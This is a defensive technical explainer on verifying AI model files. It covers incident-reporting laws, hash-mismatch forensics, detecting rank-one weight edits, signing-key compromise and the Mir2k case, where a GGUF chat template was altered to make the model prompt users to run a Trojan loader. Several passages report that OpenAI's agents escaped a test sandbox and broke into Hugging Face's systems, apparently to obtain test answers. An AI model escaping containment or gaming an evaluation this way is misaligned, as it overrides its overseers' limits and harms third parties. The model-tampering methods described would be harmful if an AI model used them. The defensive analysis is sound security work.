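Companies do report incidents to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office. The article argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI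 and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The EU's **Cyber Resilience Act** is the law most likely to require a report about a model that nobody loaded. It applies to manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include software. SpringLex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* notes that a company can be a manufacturer even if it gives the product away. A model packaged with serving software probably counts as a product, but it is less clear whether every set of downloadable weights does.

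Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents that affect the security of their products, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. They submit each report once, through a shared EU platform.

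An incident is severe if it could damage the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or lead to malicious code in the product or on a user's systems. SAFECode, an industry group for software security, gives the example of an attacker inserting malicious code into the update channel. The altered toy model fits that example well. The producer would probably have to report the incident even if every customer's check had blocked the model, because the test includes harm an incident could cause.

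A customer that only runs the model for itself is not the manufacturer and has no reporting duty here. If the attacker had altered the file in the customer's own storage, the producer would probably have nothing to report either. When the classification is uncertain, Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* suggests considering a voluntary report. It adds that the duty covers products already on the market, including those the manufacturer no longer supports.

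Two other EU laws, **NIS2 and DORA**, apply to the organisation that runs the model if it is in an industry they cover. NIS2 is a cybersecurity directive for important industries such as energy, transport and health, and each member state implements it through its own law. As adopted in 2022, Article 23 requires a report when an incident causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. The organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of the notification.

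NIS2 defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised a system but didn't. Organisations may report near misses voluntarily. A model that the verifier blocked on arrival fits this definition well, so the first customer would usually have no duty to report it. The second customer should probably report if the script reached credentials for an important service.

DORA requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to report a major incident within 4 hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. They must send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first report, and a final report a month later. Broadly, an incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves a successful break-in that may lead to data losses or crosses two further thresholds. An incident crosses one of these thresholds if it lasts more than 24 hours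 or causes more than two hours of downtime in a service that supports a critical function.

If the second customer were a bank, it would probably have a major incident. The first usually would not, but failing closed could cause one. If the refused model supported payments and the bank had no fallback, a long outage affecting many clients might cross two thresholds, even if the cause were a lost signature.

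California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. An unauthorised change to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as do some cases in which a model escapes control or deceives its developer.

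New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Amendments agreed at the signing brought it closer to California's law and set it to take effect on 1 January 2027. Under either law, the blocked model would almost certainly not be reportable. The model that served for three days would be reportable only in extreme circumstances, and its developer would be the one required to report it.

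| Law | First report due | Blocked before serving | Served for three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | at most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | no | not before December 2027; then only after serious harm |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days | only if the producer suffered a serious breach | the same, or if serious harm followed |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours | customer no; producer probably yes | customer no; producer probably yes |
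| NIS2 | 24 hours | usually no; may report a near miss | probably yes, if serious disruption or damage is possible |
| DORA | 4 hours after classification; 24 hours after awareness | no, unless the outage is itself a major incident | probably yes, if a critical service is affected |
| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | no | only after death, injury or catastrophic harm |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | no | not before January 2027; then much as in California |

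If the script copied personal data during those three days, the organisation normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator under GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that all 50 US states also have breach laws, and advises asking a lawyer which rules apply.

### When the clock starts

Most of these deadlines start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, which is usually later than the failed check. Microchip's *In Case of Incident*, a chipmaker's guide to the Cyber Resilience Act, describes awareness as a reasonable degree of certainty. Unusual activity does not meet that standard until an assessment confirms that it was malicious.

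Suppose a bank's check fails at 22:14 on Monday, and staff then find that another server has been running the same model for three days. At 11:00 on Tuesday, an analyst confirms that the added script steals credentials. The bank classifies the incident as major at noon, so its first DORA report is due by 16:00. If the producer learns of the script from the bank at 13:00 and confirms it by 15:00, its early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act is due by 15:00 on Wednesday, and its full notification by 15:00 on Friday.

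Four hours is very little time to find a lawyer, agree on the facts and fill in a form, so a lawyer joins at level 3 of the severity scale, when an attack is likely but unconfirmed. Delaying the analysis to postpone awareness would be risky, because a regulator could ask why a failed check sat unexamined for a week. For every failure, staff should therefore record when the check failed, when someone began to assess it, and when they became reasonably certain of the cause.

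## How is the root cause found?

Many of those deadlines depend on when staff become reasonably certain of the cause, which they do mostly by ruling out alternatives. A wrong hash can come from a faulty verifier, a broken transfer, a bad disk, an edit inside the organisation or a change at the producer. No published procedure seems to order the tests for these causes, so the sequence below is an inference. It starts with quick tests that rule out many causes whether they pass or fail.

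In a hypothetical case, a producer splits a 140-gigabyte model into 30 files called shards. A server rejects the model because shard 17 has the wrong hash. The signature is valid, and the other 29 shards match the manifest.

### Five tests

| Test | Result | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Check the same files with a clean verifier | they pass | a lasting change to the files |
| | the same wrong hash | a fault in the first verifier or its machine |
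| Fetch a second copy by another route | it passes | a wrong manifest, or a change at that source |
| | the same wrong hash | random damage in transfer or on disk |
| Compare the replicas | one is wrong and the rest match | shared storage that was already bad when the others loaded |
| | several have the same wrong hash | a single faulty server |
| Look up the wrong hash in the producer's records | it belongs to another release | damage, or an attacker's own edit |
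| Read the write logs | no write since the last pass | an ordinary edit through the storage service |

A clean verifier is a fresh installation on a machine that has never handled this model. Before using it on shard 17, the analyst should confirm that it passes an intact model and rejects a copy of that model with one byte changed. If it fails either test, its result on shard 17 can't be trusted. The analyst should also look up the expected signer again instead of copying the old settings, because a copied typo would cause the same failure on both machines.

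The analyst should fetch the second copy by a route that overlaps as little as possible with the first, because two downloads through the same mirror will match even if the mirror caused the fault. If shard 17 came from a hub through the company's own mirror, the analyst could download it from the producer's catalogue over a different connection. The analyst also has to request exactly the same version, since the producer may have released a new one in the meantime.

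If the second copy also has a wrong hash, but a different one from the first, either the transfer is unreliable or the source gives different files to different visitors. A few more downloads will usually show which, because random damage produces a new hash nearly every time, while a source with two versions of the file keeps producing the same two hashes.

Comparing replicas works best when they started at different times. Suppose an organisation first turned on its integrity check on Thursday, after 20 servers had loaded the model earlier that week. The twelve that loaded it before 14:00 on Tuesday have the correct version of a shard, and the eight that loaded it later all have the same wrong version. Somebody overwriting the shard in shared storage at about 14:00 could explain this pattern, but a bad disk in one server could not.

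Next, the analyst fetches the producer's manifest again and compares it with the one the verifier used. If the wrong hash appears in the manifest of an older release, somebody has delivered the wrong version, by accident or on purpose. The analyst can also search the transparency log for unannounced manifests signed under the producer's identity. Finding none is weak evidence that none exist if the producer signs with a key it holds, because those signatures need not appear in any public record.

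The producer's record can also be wrong. *a subset of linux packages returning incorrect digests* (2023), a status notice from the software company HashiCorp, describes a partial outage in which some of the company's Linux packages returned incorrect digests. HashiCorp published corrected digests and closed the incident on 1 February 2023. A customer who checked an affected package could have got a mismatch on a good file. Only the producer can confirm such a mistake, and it should do so through a channel other than the one that delivered the bad record.

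Staff read the logs last because they take the longest to read, but should copy them at the start, before they expire. The useful entries are those between the last passing check and the first failure. In the example, the storage log might show that an account called "model-convert" wrote shard 17 at 14:03 on Tuesday. The build system's log might then show which job ran at that minute, what code it used and who started it. If the model is a container image, the registry's log can show when somebody moved a version name to a different image. Timestamps may not match across logs, because system clocks can differ by minutes and one log may use local time while another uses UTC.

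A matching log entry is a strong lead, but it identifies only an account. Several people may share that account, or someone may have stolen its password. A missing entry is even weaker evidence. A decaying disk can change data without creating a log entry, but an intruder can also avoid leaving one by writing to the disk directly or deleting the log afterwards. Many storage services also don't record writes to individual files unless someone has turned that feature on.

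### Narrowing the difference down to bits

The logs may show when shard 17 changed, but to see what changed, the analyst has to compare the file with a good copy. The other 29 shards match, so only this one is needed. It is about 4.7 gigabytes, which the disk in Kliukovkin's tests would read in roughly 36 seconds.

Suppose the shards are in the safetensors format, so each begins with a header that lists its tensors. The analyst works inwards:

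1. Compare the sizes of the good and the failed file.
2. Compare the two headers as text.
3. Match the tensors by name and hash each one separately. Shard 17 has 24.
4. In any tensor that differs, compare the weights one at a time, and note how many changed, where they are and by how much.
5. If only a few weights changed, compare their individual bits.

Comparing the failed file with a good copy may not be possible if the producer has withdrawn the release. Hashes of individual layers can then help locate the change. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that signs models on a graphics processor and can store a hash for each layer as well as one for the whole model. The layer hashes are designed for cases such as fine-tuning, where an auditor wants to confirm that only certain layers changed. Using them to locate an unexplained mismatch is an inference, but a simple one, because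 a layer with the wrong hash is a layer that changed.

One of the methods in Sentry is a Merkle tree. Software divides the data into blocks and hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains at the top. If the producer keeps the whole tree, the analyst can build a tree for the failed file in the same way and compare the two from the top down. At each level, the analyst compares the next two hashes with the producer's and follows the one that differs. With 4,700 blocks of one megabyte, a single bad block takes about 13 steps to find. The analyst still has to hash the whole failed file once, so the main benefit is that the producer doesn't have to supply another copy of the shard.

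Comparing layer hashes shows which layer changed, but not how it changed. The analyst needs the original weights to tell a flipped bit from a deliberate edit.

### Four ways shard 17 could differ

The same "hash mismatch" message could come from any of these four invented cases:

| | Flipped bit | Truncated tail | Changed header | Low-rank edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File size | the same | 3.1 GB instead of 4.7 GB | 48 bytes longer | the same |
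| Header | the same | the same | different | the same |
| Tensors that differ | 1 of 24 | 1 cut short, 8 missing | none | 1 of 24 |
| Weights that differ | 1 | all those after the cut | none | most of the 235 million in one matrix |

A single flipped bit suggests faulty memory or a faulty disk. Its effect depends on which bit flipped. Models often store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the exponent bits set a number's scale and other bits set its finer value. If a weight was 0.5, flipping the lowest bit gives about 0.504, which nobody would notice. Flipping the top exponent bit gives about 1.7 × 10^38, and the model would probably produce nonsense. To check for a hardware fault, the analyst can read the file again, test the server's memory and look for disk errors. None of this rules out an attacker, who could have deliberately flipped a bit that has a large effect.

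The location of a changed bit also affects how likely it is that the change was random. In the toy model from earlier, the configuration changed from 4096 to 4097, which is a one-bit change because the characters 6 and 7 differ by one bit. But if a configuration file is about one kilobyte, the weights are 140 gigabytes, and random flips are equally likely everywhere, they will hit the weights about 140 million times for every hit on that file. A one-bit change in the configuration is therefore more suspicious than one in the weights, and an ordinary edit by a colleague is probably the first thing to rule out.

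The truncated shard looks like the result of an interrupted download or a full disk. To confirm that nothing else is wrong with it, the analyst can hash the first 3.1 gigabytes of the good copy. If the result matches the failed file's hash, the failed file is the good one with its end missing. Some download programs reserve the full space in advance, so an interrupted download can have the right size but end in a long run of zeros.

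A truncated safetensors file will not load, because the loader rejects a file unless the listed tensors fill it exactly, as Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. But an attacker could cut the connection to make the server retry, then supply an altered file on the second attempt. The transfer log should therefore show why the download stopped, and the replacement file must itself pass the check.

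The header probably changed because somebody loaded the shard and saved it again with another version of the software. The header can hold notes about the file, and 48 extra bytes of notes would be harmless. But the header also determines which weights belong to which name. An attacker could swap the positions listed for two matrices of the same shape, which would make the model use each matrix in the wrong layer without changing any byte of the weights. Matching tensors by name catches this swap, but hashing all the weights as one block would miss it.

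In any of these cases, the best confirmation is to reproduce the wrong hash. The analyst applies the suspected change to a good copy and hashes the result. If it matches the wrong hash, the analyst has found the whole difference between the files, but not who or what caused it. If repeating Tuesday's conversion job with the same inputs produces the wrong hash again, the job can account for the change, although someone may have tampered with the job itself.

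Some investigations will not find the cause. A bit that flipped once may never flip again, and the server may pass every hardware test. The record should then state that the cause is unknown and list what the tests ruled out. If it says "probably a disk fault", whoever investigates the next failure could easily treat that guess as an established fact.

### Edits to a single matrix

The low-rank edit is the most worrying of the four because random faults almost never look like it. Editing methods can change what a model answers about one subject without changing most of its other answers. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) describes the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and others introduced in 2022 and which makes a small correction to one weight matrix in a middle layer. The security company Mithril used ROME to build PoisonGPT, a demonstration of a tampered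 model.

The mathematics explains both the method and the traces it leaves. A matrix W turns an input vector k into an output vector Wk. Suppose k is the input that the model produces for one subject, and an attacker wants the output v instead. The simplest edit is:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. Any input at right angles to k gives the same output as before, so the edit has little effect on other subjects. ROME's own formula also accounts for which inputs are common, so that the edit changes their outputs less.

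The difference D = W′ − W is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. Such a matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. For example, a 3-by-3 D might have rows (3, 0, −1), (6, 0, −2) and (−3, 0, 1). The large matrix in shard 17 has 8,192 rows and 28,672 columns, or about 235 million weights, but a rank-one change to it can be specified with only 36,864 numbers.

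An analyst with both copies can test for this directly. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, splits D into rank-one pieces and gives the size of each, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on from the largest down. The share of the change that lies in the largest piece is:

σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

For an exact rank-one edit, the share is 100 per cent. If random noise of equal strength had changed every weight, the share would be about 0.03 per cent for a matrix of this size. A real edit will fall short of 100 per cent because the file stores each weight in 16 bits, and rounding removes some of the smallest changes.

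A high share shows that the change to the matrix was structured. It doesn't show bad intent, since an engineer may have used the same method to correct an outdated fact. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning, also produces low-rank changes when someone merges the result into the weights. These changes usually have a higher rank, such as 16, and affect many layers, so they would normally alter most of the 30 shards. An edit confined to one matrix fits ROME better, although a team could train a LoRA adapter for just one matrix, and an attacker could add random noise to disguise an edit.

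If D is the column c times the row r, then r can help the analyst find out what the edit does, because for any input x the edit changes the output by c multiplied by r·x. On an isolated machine, the analyst can run many varied texts through the original model, record the vectors that reach this matrix and sort the texts by the size of r·x. The edit affects the texts at the top most, and they may have a subject in common. The analyst can then ask both models about that subject and compare the answers. This procedure is inferred from the algebra, and it will fail if none of the texts covers the right subject. A general benchmark would be a poor substitute, because one changed fact among thousands barely changes the score.

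Reversing the edit is easy with a signed original. Subtracting D restores the old weights, but copying the good shard back is simpler and avoids rounding errors. Without an original, someone has to recognise the edit from the altered weights alone, which is much harder. Liu and Tsai's statistics, for example, missed a targeted edit to the embedding even with comparison files.

An attacker can also edit the weights after the check. Stojaczyk and Tinoco demonstrated this with a small language model and a handful of questions and answers. A malicious software library inserted itself into PyTorch, the program that ran the model, and changed the weights in the graphics processor's memory when the model switched to answering mode. The model then gave a fundamentally different answer to the same question, although the files on disk hadn't changed. Sentry can check weights as they arrive in the processor's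 memory, but Gan and Ghodsi assume that tampering happens before then, so Sentry could also miss a later edit.

Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells a sensor that links each operation on the graphics processor to the code that requested it. They report catching the edit this way, and also describe early research on detecting the changed weights themselves. Their evidence is one demonstration on one small model, with no success rate or count of false alarms, so it shows that detection is possible but not how reliable it would be on a busy server. For an investigator, it mostly means that intact files don't rule out tampering when a model gives strange answers, so the libraries the server loaded need checking too.

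### Mir2k, November 2026: a changed header with a purpose

GGUF files, unlike safetensors files, usually carry their chat template in the header, so someone can change a model's instructions without touching its weights. The two malicious GGUF models whose trigger arrived after the malware caused harm through a changed header.

An account called Mir2k published both models on Hugging Face. According to ThreatRoundup, the account created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected other companies to release. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the uploads of the two working models to 22 and 24 November. Both had harmless templates when they were uploaded, but they already contained the malware, a Windows Trojan, after the last tensor.

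On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both templates twice. The new instructions made the model begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If a user ran that line, it extracted the Trojan from the model file and started it. The second version searched for the file in the user's whole profile instead of only the Downloads folder. The Trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. By 27 November people had downloaded the two models 1,946 times, though nobody knows how many machines the Trojan infected. Hugging Face had disabled both repositories by 29 November.

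No account of the case mentions a failed hash check, so this is inference. If a team had downloaded the first model on 25 November, tested it, pinned its hash and fetched it from the hub again two days later to deploy it, the hash would no longer have matched because of the new template. The deployment would have failed, which would have kept the trigger out.

An investigator who stopped at the first plausible explanation could have let the armed file in. A second download would have given the same wrong hash, ruling out random damage. The hub's history would have shown that the change came from the publisher's own account. Comparing the tensors by name would probably have shown that they were all identical, and the antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert. All of this fits a routine template update. An engineer who accepted that explanation might have put the new hash into the configuration,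 and the check would then have approved the armed file and rejected the earlier, unarmed one.

The main victims would probably have been developers who ran the model on their own Windows computers. The PowerShell line can only extract from a copy of the model file on the same machine, and most users of a hosted service would not have had one.

Reading the difference between the two templates would have exposed the attack within minutes, because a template has no ordinary reason to contain PowerShell. Responders should therefore accept a new hash only after someone has read what changed and can explain why. A publisher's signature wouldn't replace that step here, because Mir2k was the publisher and a signature from the account would also have been valid on the malicious version.

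The pinned copy was malicious too, but the team could not have learned this from its hash. Cornelißen recommends recording both the commit (the exact saved version on the hub) and the SHA-256 hash of each version a team has checked. The team could have found the Trojan by checking for data after the last tensor. The first of the two files had about 12 megabytes there, made up of an 11.5-megabyte Trojan and, as Düzgün found, half a megabyte of filler. The filler would have hidden the Trojan from a scanner that reads only the last few kilobytes. In the second file, Mir2k had compressed the Trojan so that scanners wouldn't recognise it.

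Düzgün also released gguf-radar, a tool that looks for suspicious templates and extra bytes without running the model. The tool was two days old when Cornelißen wrote about it, and he had not tested it. He suggests reading its code first and running it in isolation.

Düzgün's scan found three more malicious models from another account, timdedid, and Hugging Face disabled those too. On 29 November, Cornelißen found one of the files still available under a different name on Ollama, another site that distributes models. Ollama's manifest listed the file's SHA-256 hash, which matched the one Düzgün had published, so there was no need to download the model.

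### Did the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face alter any models?

When an attacker gets into the model hub, every customer may receive the same altered file. A matching second copy from the hub then can't rule out tampering, and customers partly depend on the hub's own investigation. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test, Hugging Face had to determine whether the files it hosted had been altered.

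Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports no evidence that anyone tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are applications the site hosts. It makes a stronger claim about the company's own software, which it says was "verified clean". The company published a detailed technical report on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the report's summary, which says the intruders accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

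The published method of checking covers software better than models. According to noze's summary of the July report, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the company's published container images and packages matched their expected digests, and a review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. Neither the first disclosure nor these two summaries describe a similar comparison with known values for the millions of models on the site. Customers therefore can't tell whether "no evidence of tampering" is based on a thorough check of every file or a search of the logs.

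OpenAI's own account (2026), published on 21 July, covers what its models were looking for and how they got in, but not whether they changed any hosted model. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the intruding agents modified a private source repository on 13 July and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the main code. The request was closed and its branch deleted without a merge, release or deployment. This seems to conflict with the Hugging Face reviewers' finding of no unauthorised commits, but the two accounts may be compatible if the reviewers meant that no unauthorised change remained or reached a product.

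Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a finding that no unauthorised package shipped doesn't mean the intruders were unable to write one. The same caution applies to models. The public evidence makes altered models look unlikely, but some of it concerns motive, which is weaker evidence than a matching hash. Both companies concluded that the agents were after the answers to a test and had little reason to change anyone's weights.

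Customers can get stronger evidence for the models they use. The recovered activity ran from 9 to 13 July, so an organisation that recorded a model's hash before 9 July can compare it with the hub's current copy. A match shows that this copy is unchanged, and the organisation does not have to rely on Hugging Face's investigation. A valid signature from the producer gives similar assurance without an earlier record, provided the intruders could never have reached the producer's key. If a model has no signature and the organisation first downloaded it during those five days, the best option is probably to ask the producer for the hash of the original files.

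## What if the signer, the key or the verifier is at fault?

If someone steals the producer's signing key, an altered model can pass every signature check, so passing no longer shows that a model is unaltered. If a customer serves 12 models signed with that key, all 12 are in doubt even if they pass, whereas an altered configuration file in one model would put only that model in doubt.

A failed signature check is unlikely to reveal that a signing key was stolen. More likely clues are a file that passes the signature check but doesn't match its pinned hash, a signed version that the producer never announced, or a warning from the producer.

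With keyless signing, the damage depends on what the attacker has taken over. This table summarizes the main cases from Sigstore's *Threat Model*. The recovery step for an identity provider is an inference.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | How to recover |
|---|---|---|
| One signer's login account | sign anything that account may sign | the owner regains the account |
| An identity provider, such as Google | sign as any of its users | customers stop accepting that provider |
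| Sigstore's certificate authority | get a certificate in anybody's name | the trust root withdraws trust in the authority |
| The transparency log | make signatures from outside a certificate's lifetime look valid, or hide genuine ones | the trust root names a new log; monitors may spot deletions |
| The trust root | replace all of these services | Sigstore's administrators can't, unless they regain the root |

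### Responding to a stolen key

CoSAI advises customers to trust an identity less after it has made a false claim, but gives no procedure for a stolen key. Sigstore's *Don't Panic* gives a procedure for a hijacked account that signs container images. The steps below adapt it to a key that signs models, so parts of them are inferred.

1. Stop trusting the key. Staff remove it from the accepted list of every verifier, including those on test systems. Every model signed with it will then fail, and new replicas won't start. To avoid a long outage, the customer can temporarily accept specific models by pinned hash, if the hashes come from records older than the theft.

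2. Find the earliest possible misuse, which may be well before the first known misuse. Suppose the first strange signature dates from 20 May, the intruder's first recorded login is on 9 May, and the server's logs begin on 1 May. The intruder could have arrived before the logs begin. If staff put the key on that server on 3 March, the cut-off date is 3 March.

3. List everything the key signed. The producer's release records cover the genuine signatures. But a thief with a copy of the key can sign on a private computer and leave no record, so the list of bad signatures may never be complete. Customers should therefore work from a list of models known to be good.

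4. Verify the models again from independent records, such as hashes that a customer pinned before 3 March or an offline backup. A fresh copy from the producer's storage isn't independent if the thief could write there. For container images, Sigstore considers a full rebuild the safest repair in most cases. A model producer can rarely do the same, because retraining is expensive and probably won't reproduce the same bytes.

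5. Sign the verified models with a new key. A script that signs whatever is in storage could give an altered model a valid new signature. Signing takes moments, but hashing 40 models of 140 gigabytes would take about 13 hours at the speed of Kliukovkin's disk.

6. Distribute the new trust root, meaning the new public key or certificate. An announcement signed only with the old key proves nothing, since the thief could have written it. Customers should confirm the new key's fingerprint by two routes, for example the producer's website and a known contact. They also have to delete the old key, because a verifier that accepts both keys still accepts the thief's signatures.

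Staff should also block each known bad model by its hash. Its signature stays mathematically valid, so any verifier that someone forgot to update would still accept it.

### Separating old signatures from the thief's

Most of a stolen key's signatures probably date from before the theft, so rejecting all of them would be wasteful. But a verifier can't rely on the signer's date to identify the earlier ones, because a thief can set a computer's clock to any day.

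A trusted timestamp comes from somebody else. The signer sends a hash of the signature to a timestamp service, which adds the time and signs both. Sigstore's transparency log also supplies a signed time when it accepts an entry. With a cut-off date of 3 March, a customer could sort three signatures like this:

| Model | Time from an independent source | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 January | keep accepting it |
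| B | 18 April | reject it until an independent record confirms the files |
| C | none, though the signer's own date is 10 January | treat it like B |

The same rule can apply to Sigstore's own keys. The project's trust root can mark a key as compromised from a certain time, and verifiers can still accept legitimate signatures made before then. An organisation that accepts held keys could write a similar rule into its own policy.

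Without timestamps, all 40 models have to go through step 4, and nobody can clear a model whose original hash was never recorded. A customer's own records can partly replace the timestamps. If a customer verified model C on 12 January and kept the result where the thief couldn't change it, the signature must have existed by that day.

Timestamps have limits too. Sigstore acknowledges that the log's operator could forge a time more easily over a short period than a long one, so a signature made minutes before the cut-off is less trustworthy. An attacker who controlled both the log and its monitors could alter old entries, and producers might then have to sign everything again. Timestamps also don't help if the cut-off date is too late. If the theft happened on 1 February but the cut-off is after 20 February, a malicious signature from 20 February would be accepted as genuine.

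### A hijacked account leaves more evidence

Under keyless signing, an attacker who takes over a signer's login can at first do as much harm as someone who steals a signing key, but the response is easier.

| | Stolen long-lived key | Hijacked account with short-lived certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can sign | anywhere, even offline | only through Sigstore, while the login works |
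| Public record | none needed | an entry in the log for each signature |
| New signatures stop working when | every verifier rejects the key | the owner regains the account |
| Afterwards | every customer needs a new key | customers can accept the same identity again |

In step 3, the producer can search the log for the account's identity and get the hash and time of each signature. The account's owner then picks out the signatures somebody else made, which gives customers a list of hashes to block. Regaining the account doesn't cancel those signatures. Staff also need to check what else the account could reach, such as source code and cloud services.

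Sigstore recommends a second login factor for every signing account but cannot check whether an account uses one, so monitoring is important. The security company Trail of Bits has been preparing Sigstore's monitoring tool, rekor-monitor, for production use. According to the company's *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), the tool notifies owners of new signing events, and the work adds support for the newest version of the log.

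A producer should test the monitor before relying on it, for example by signing a harmless model and checking that an alert arrives. Sigstore's undated threat model describes a version that matched only exact identities and only the type of log entry that most Sigstore tools create by default. Model signatures use a DSSE envelope, which may produce a different type. Somebody also has to compare each alert with the release schedule, because the log records attackers' signatures as well as genuine ones.

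### How The Update Framework limits the damage

The response is much harder if a single key protects everything. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for distributing software updates securely, divides that power among four roles:

| Role | What it signs | Where its keys belong |
|---|---|---|
| Root | the list of keys for every role | offline |
| Targets | the hashes and sizes of the files | offline |
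| Snapshot | the current version number of each targets list | offline |
| Timestamp | the hash of the current snapshot, renewed often | online |

The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because an automatic process uses it all day. A thief who has only that key can't introduce an altered model, since the verifier also requires a valid signature from the targets role. The thief could at most hide new releases from customers.

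Each role can also require several signatures. Sigstore, which uses TUF to distribute its own trust root, describes a root with five keys, three of which must sign any change. Suppose that each key has a 1 per cent chance of theft in a year and that the thefts are independent. The chance that a thief gets at least three is:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

That is about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. The advantage is smaller if the keys share a weakness, for example if three are in the same safe. The holders can also lose two keys by accident and still sign.

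To replace a root key, the holders publish a new root list signed by enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. A verifier that has been offline for a year downloads every version it missed and checks each against the one before. If attackers steal enough root keys to meet the threshold, this method no longer works. The producer then has to deliver new keys by some other route, and the specification advises assuming that the attackers have already installed malware on affected machines.

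TUF also protects against rollback, in which an attacker serves an old version that still has a valid signature. A verifier records the highest version number it has received, so after version 8 of a list it rejects version 7. A new server has no earlier version on record, but the expiry date limits how long an attacker can get it to accept an old one. If each timestamp lasts one day, a replayed copy of version 7 expires within a day of its last genuine renewal.

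The Update Framework's *Security* describes a fast-forward attack, in which an attacker raises a version number so far that later genuine updates look old. To recover, the producer replaces the timestamp and snapshot keys, and verifiers then delete their stored records for those two roles.

If a producer deliberately returns to an older model, verifiers following these rules would refuse the old list, so the producer should sign version 9 of the list with the old model's hashes in it.

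Protecting Sigstore's trust root with TUF doesn't protect each model from rollback. Kliukovkin still lists freshness as an open question for the KServe proposal. A producer could distribute models through its own TUF repository, since TUF works with any kind of file. For a customer, the simplest defence is to pin the model's hash, which allows only one version.

### OpenAI replaced its macOS certificates twice in 2026

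There seems to be no public case of a stolen model-signing key, but OpenAI has twice replaced the certificates that identify its desktop applications. Both replacements followed attacks on third-party code that OpenAI used.

On 31 March 2026, attackers compromised Axios, a widely used code library. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), an automated workflow for signing the company's macOS applications downloaded and ran the malicious version. The workflow had access to the certificate used to sign ChatGPT Desktop, Atlas and two Codex programs. OpenAI concluded from the timing that the attackers probably hadn't obtained the certificate, but treated it as compromised.

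OpenAI announced the replacement on 10 April and said it would revoke the old certificate on 8 May. It waited because revoking the certificate could stop people from installing applications signed with it or opening them for the first time. In the meantime, it blocked new notarisations with the old certificate. Notarisation is Apple's approval of an application, and macOS by default blocks new software that lacks it. OpenAI also reviewed past notarisations for anything unexpected and checked its published software for changes. It found no misuse and promised to revoke the certificate sooner if any appeared.

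Model files have no widely used equivalent of Apple's approval, so a thief with a model-signing key needs nobody else's permission. A producer would therefore have much less reason to wait four weeks.

On 13 May, five days after the revocation date, OpenAI announced another certificate replacement. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes how malware on two employees' devices reached code repositories that contained signing certificates for several operating systems. Mac users had until 12 June to update. After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun introducing controls that would have blocked the malicious package, but it hadn't yet applied them to those two devices.

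heise online's *Alleged malware* reports that macOS labelled older versions of ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas as malware, apparently because of a revoked certificate. Current versions worked normally. Some businesses had to change their lists of permitted applications. OpenAI told them that rules based on its Apple team identifier might still work, but rules based on the certificate's fingerprint needed updating.

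If a customer pins the fingerprint of a model producer's certificate and the producer replaces that certificate, every new release will fail verification until the customer updates the fingerprint. Accepting any certificate issued to the producer avoids this, but it also accepts one that an attacker has obtained in the producer's name. Pinning the fingerprint is safer if the producer announces replacements in advance and staff can confirm them quickly.

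### When the verifier accepts too much

A verifier can also be wrong when every key is safe. Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing and checking container images, had a flaw that could let a specially made signature bundle pass even if its log entry belonged to something else (GitLab advisory *CVE-2026-22703*, 13 January 2026).

Cosign is supposed to compare the log entry with the file's hash, the signature and the signer's public key, but a flaw let a crafted bundle pass this check under certain conditions. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-22703*, an attacker still needed a stolen key or identity to exploit the flaw. The main advantage of a public log is that it lets a key's owner discover such misuse, but the attacker could attach any genuine log entry and leave no trace of the false signature in the log.

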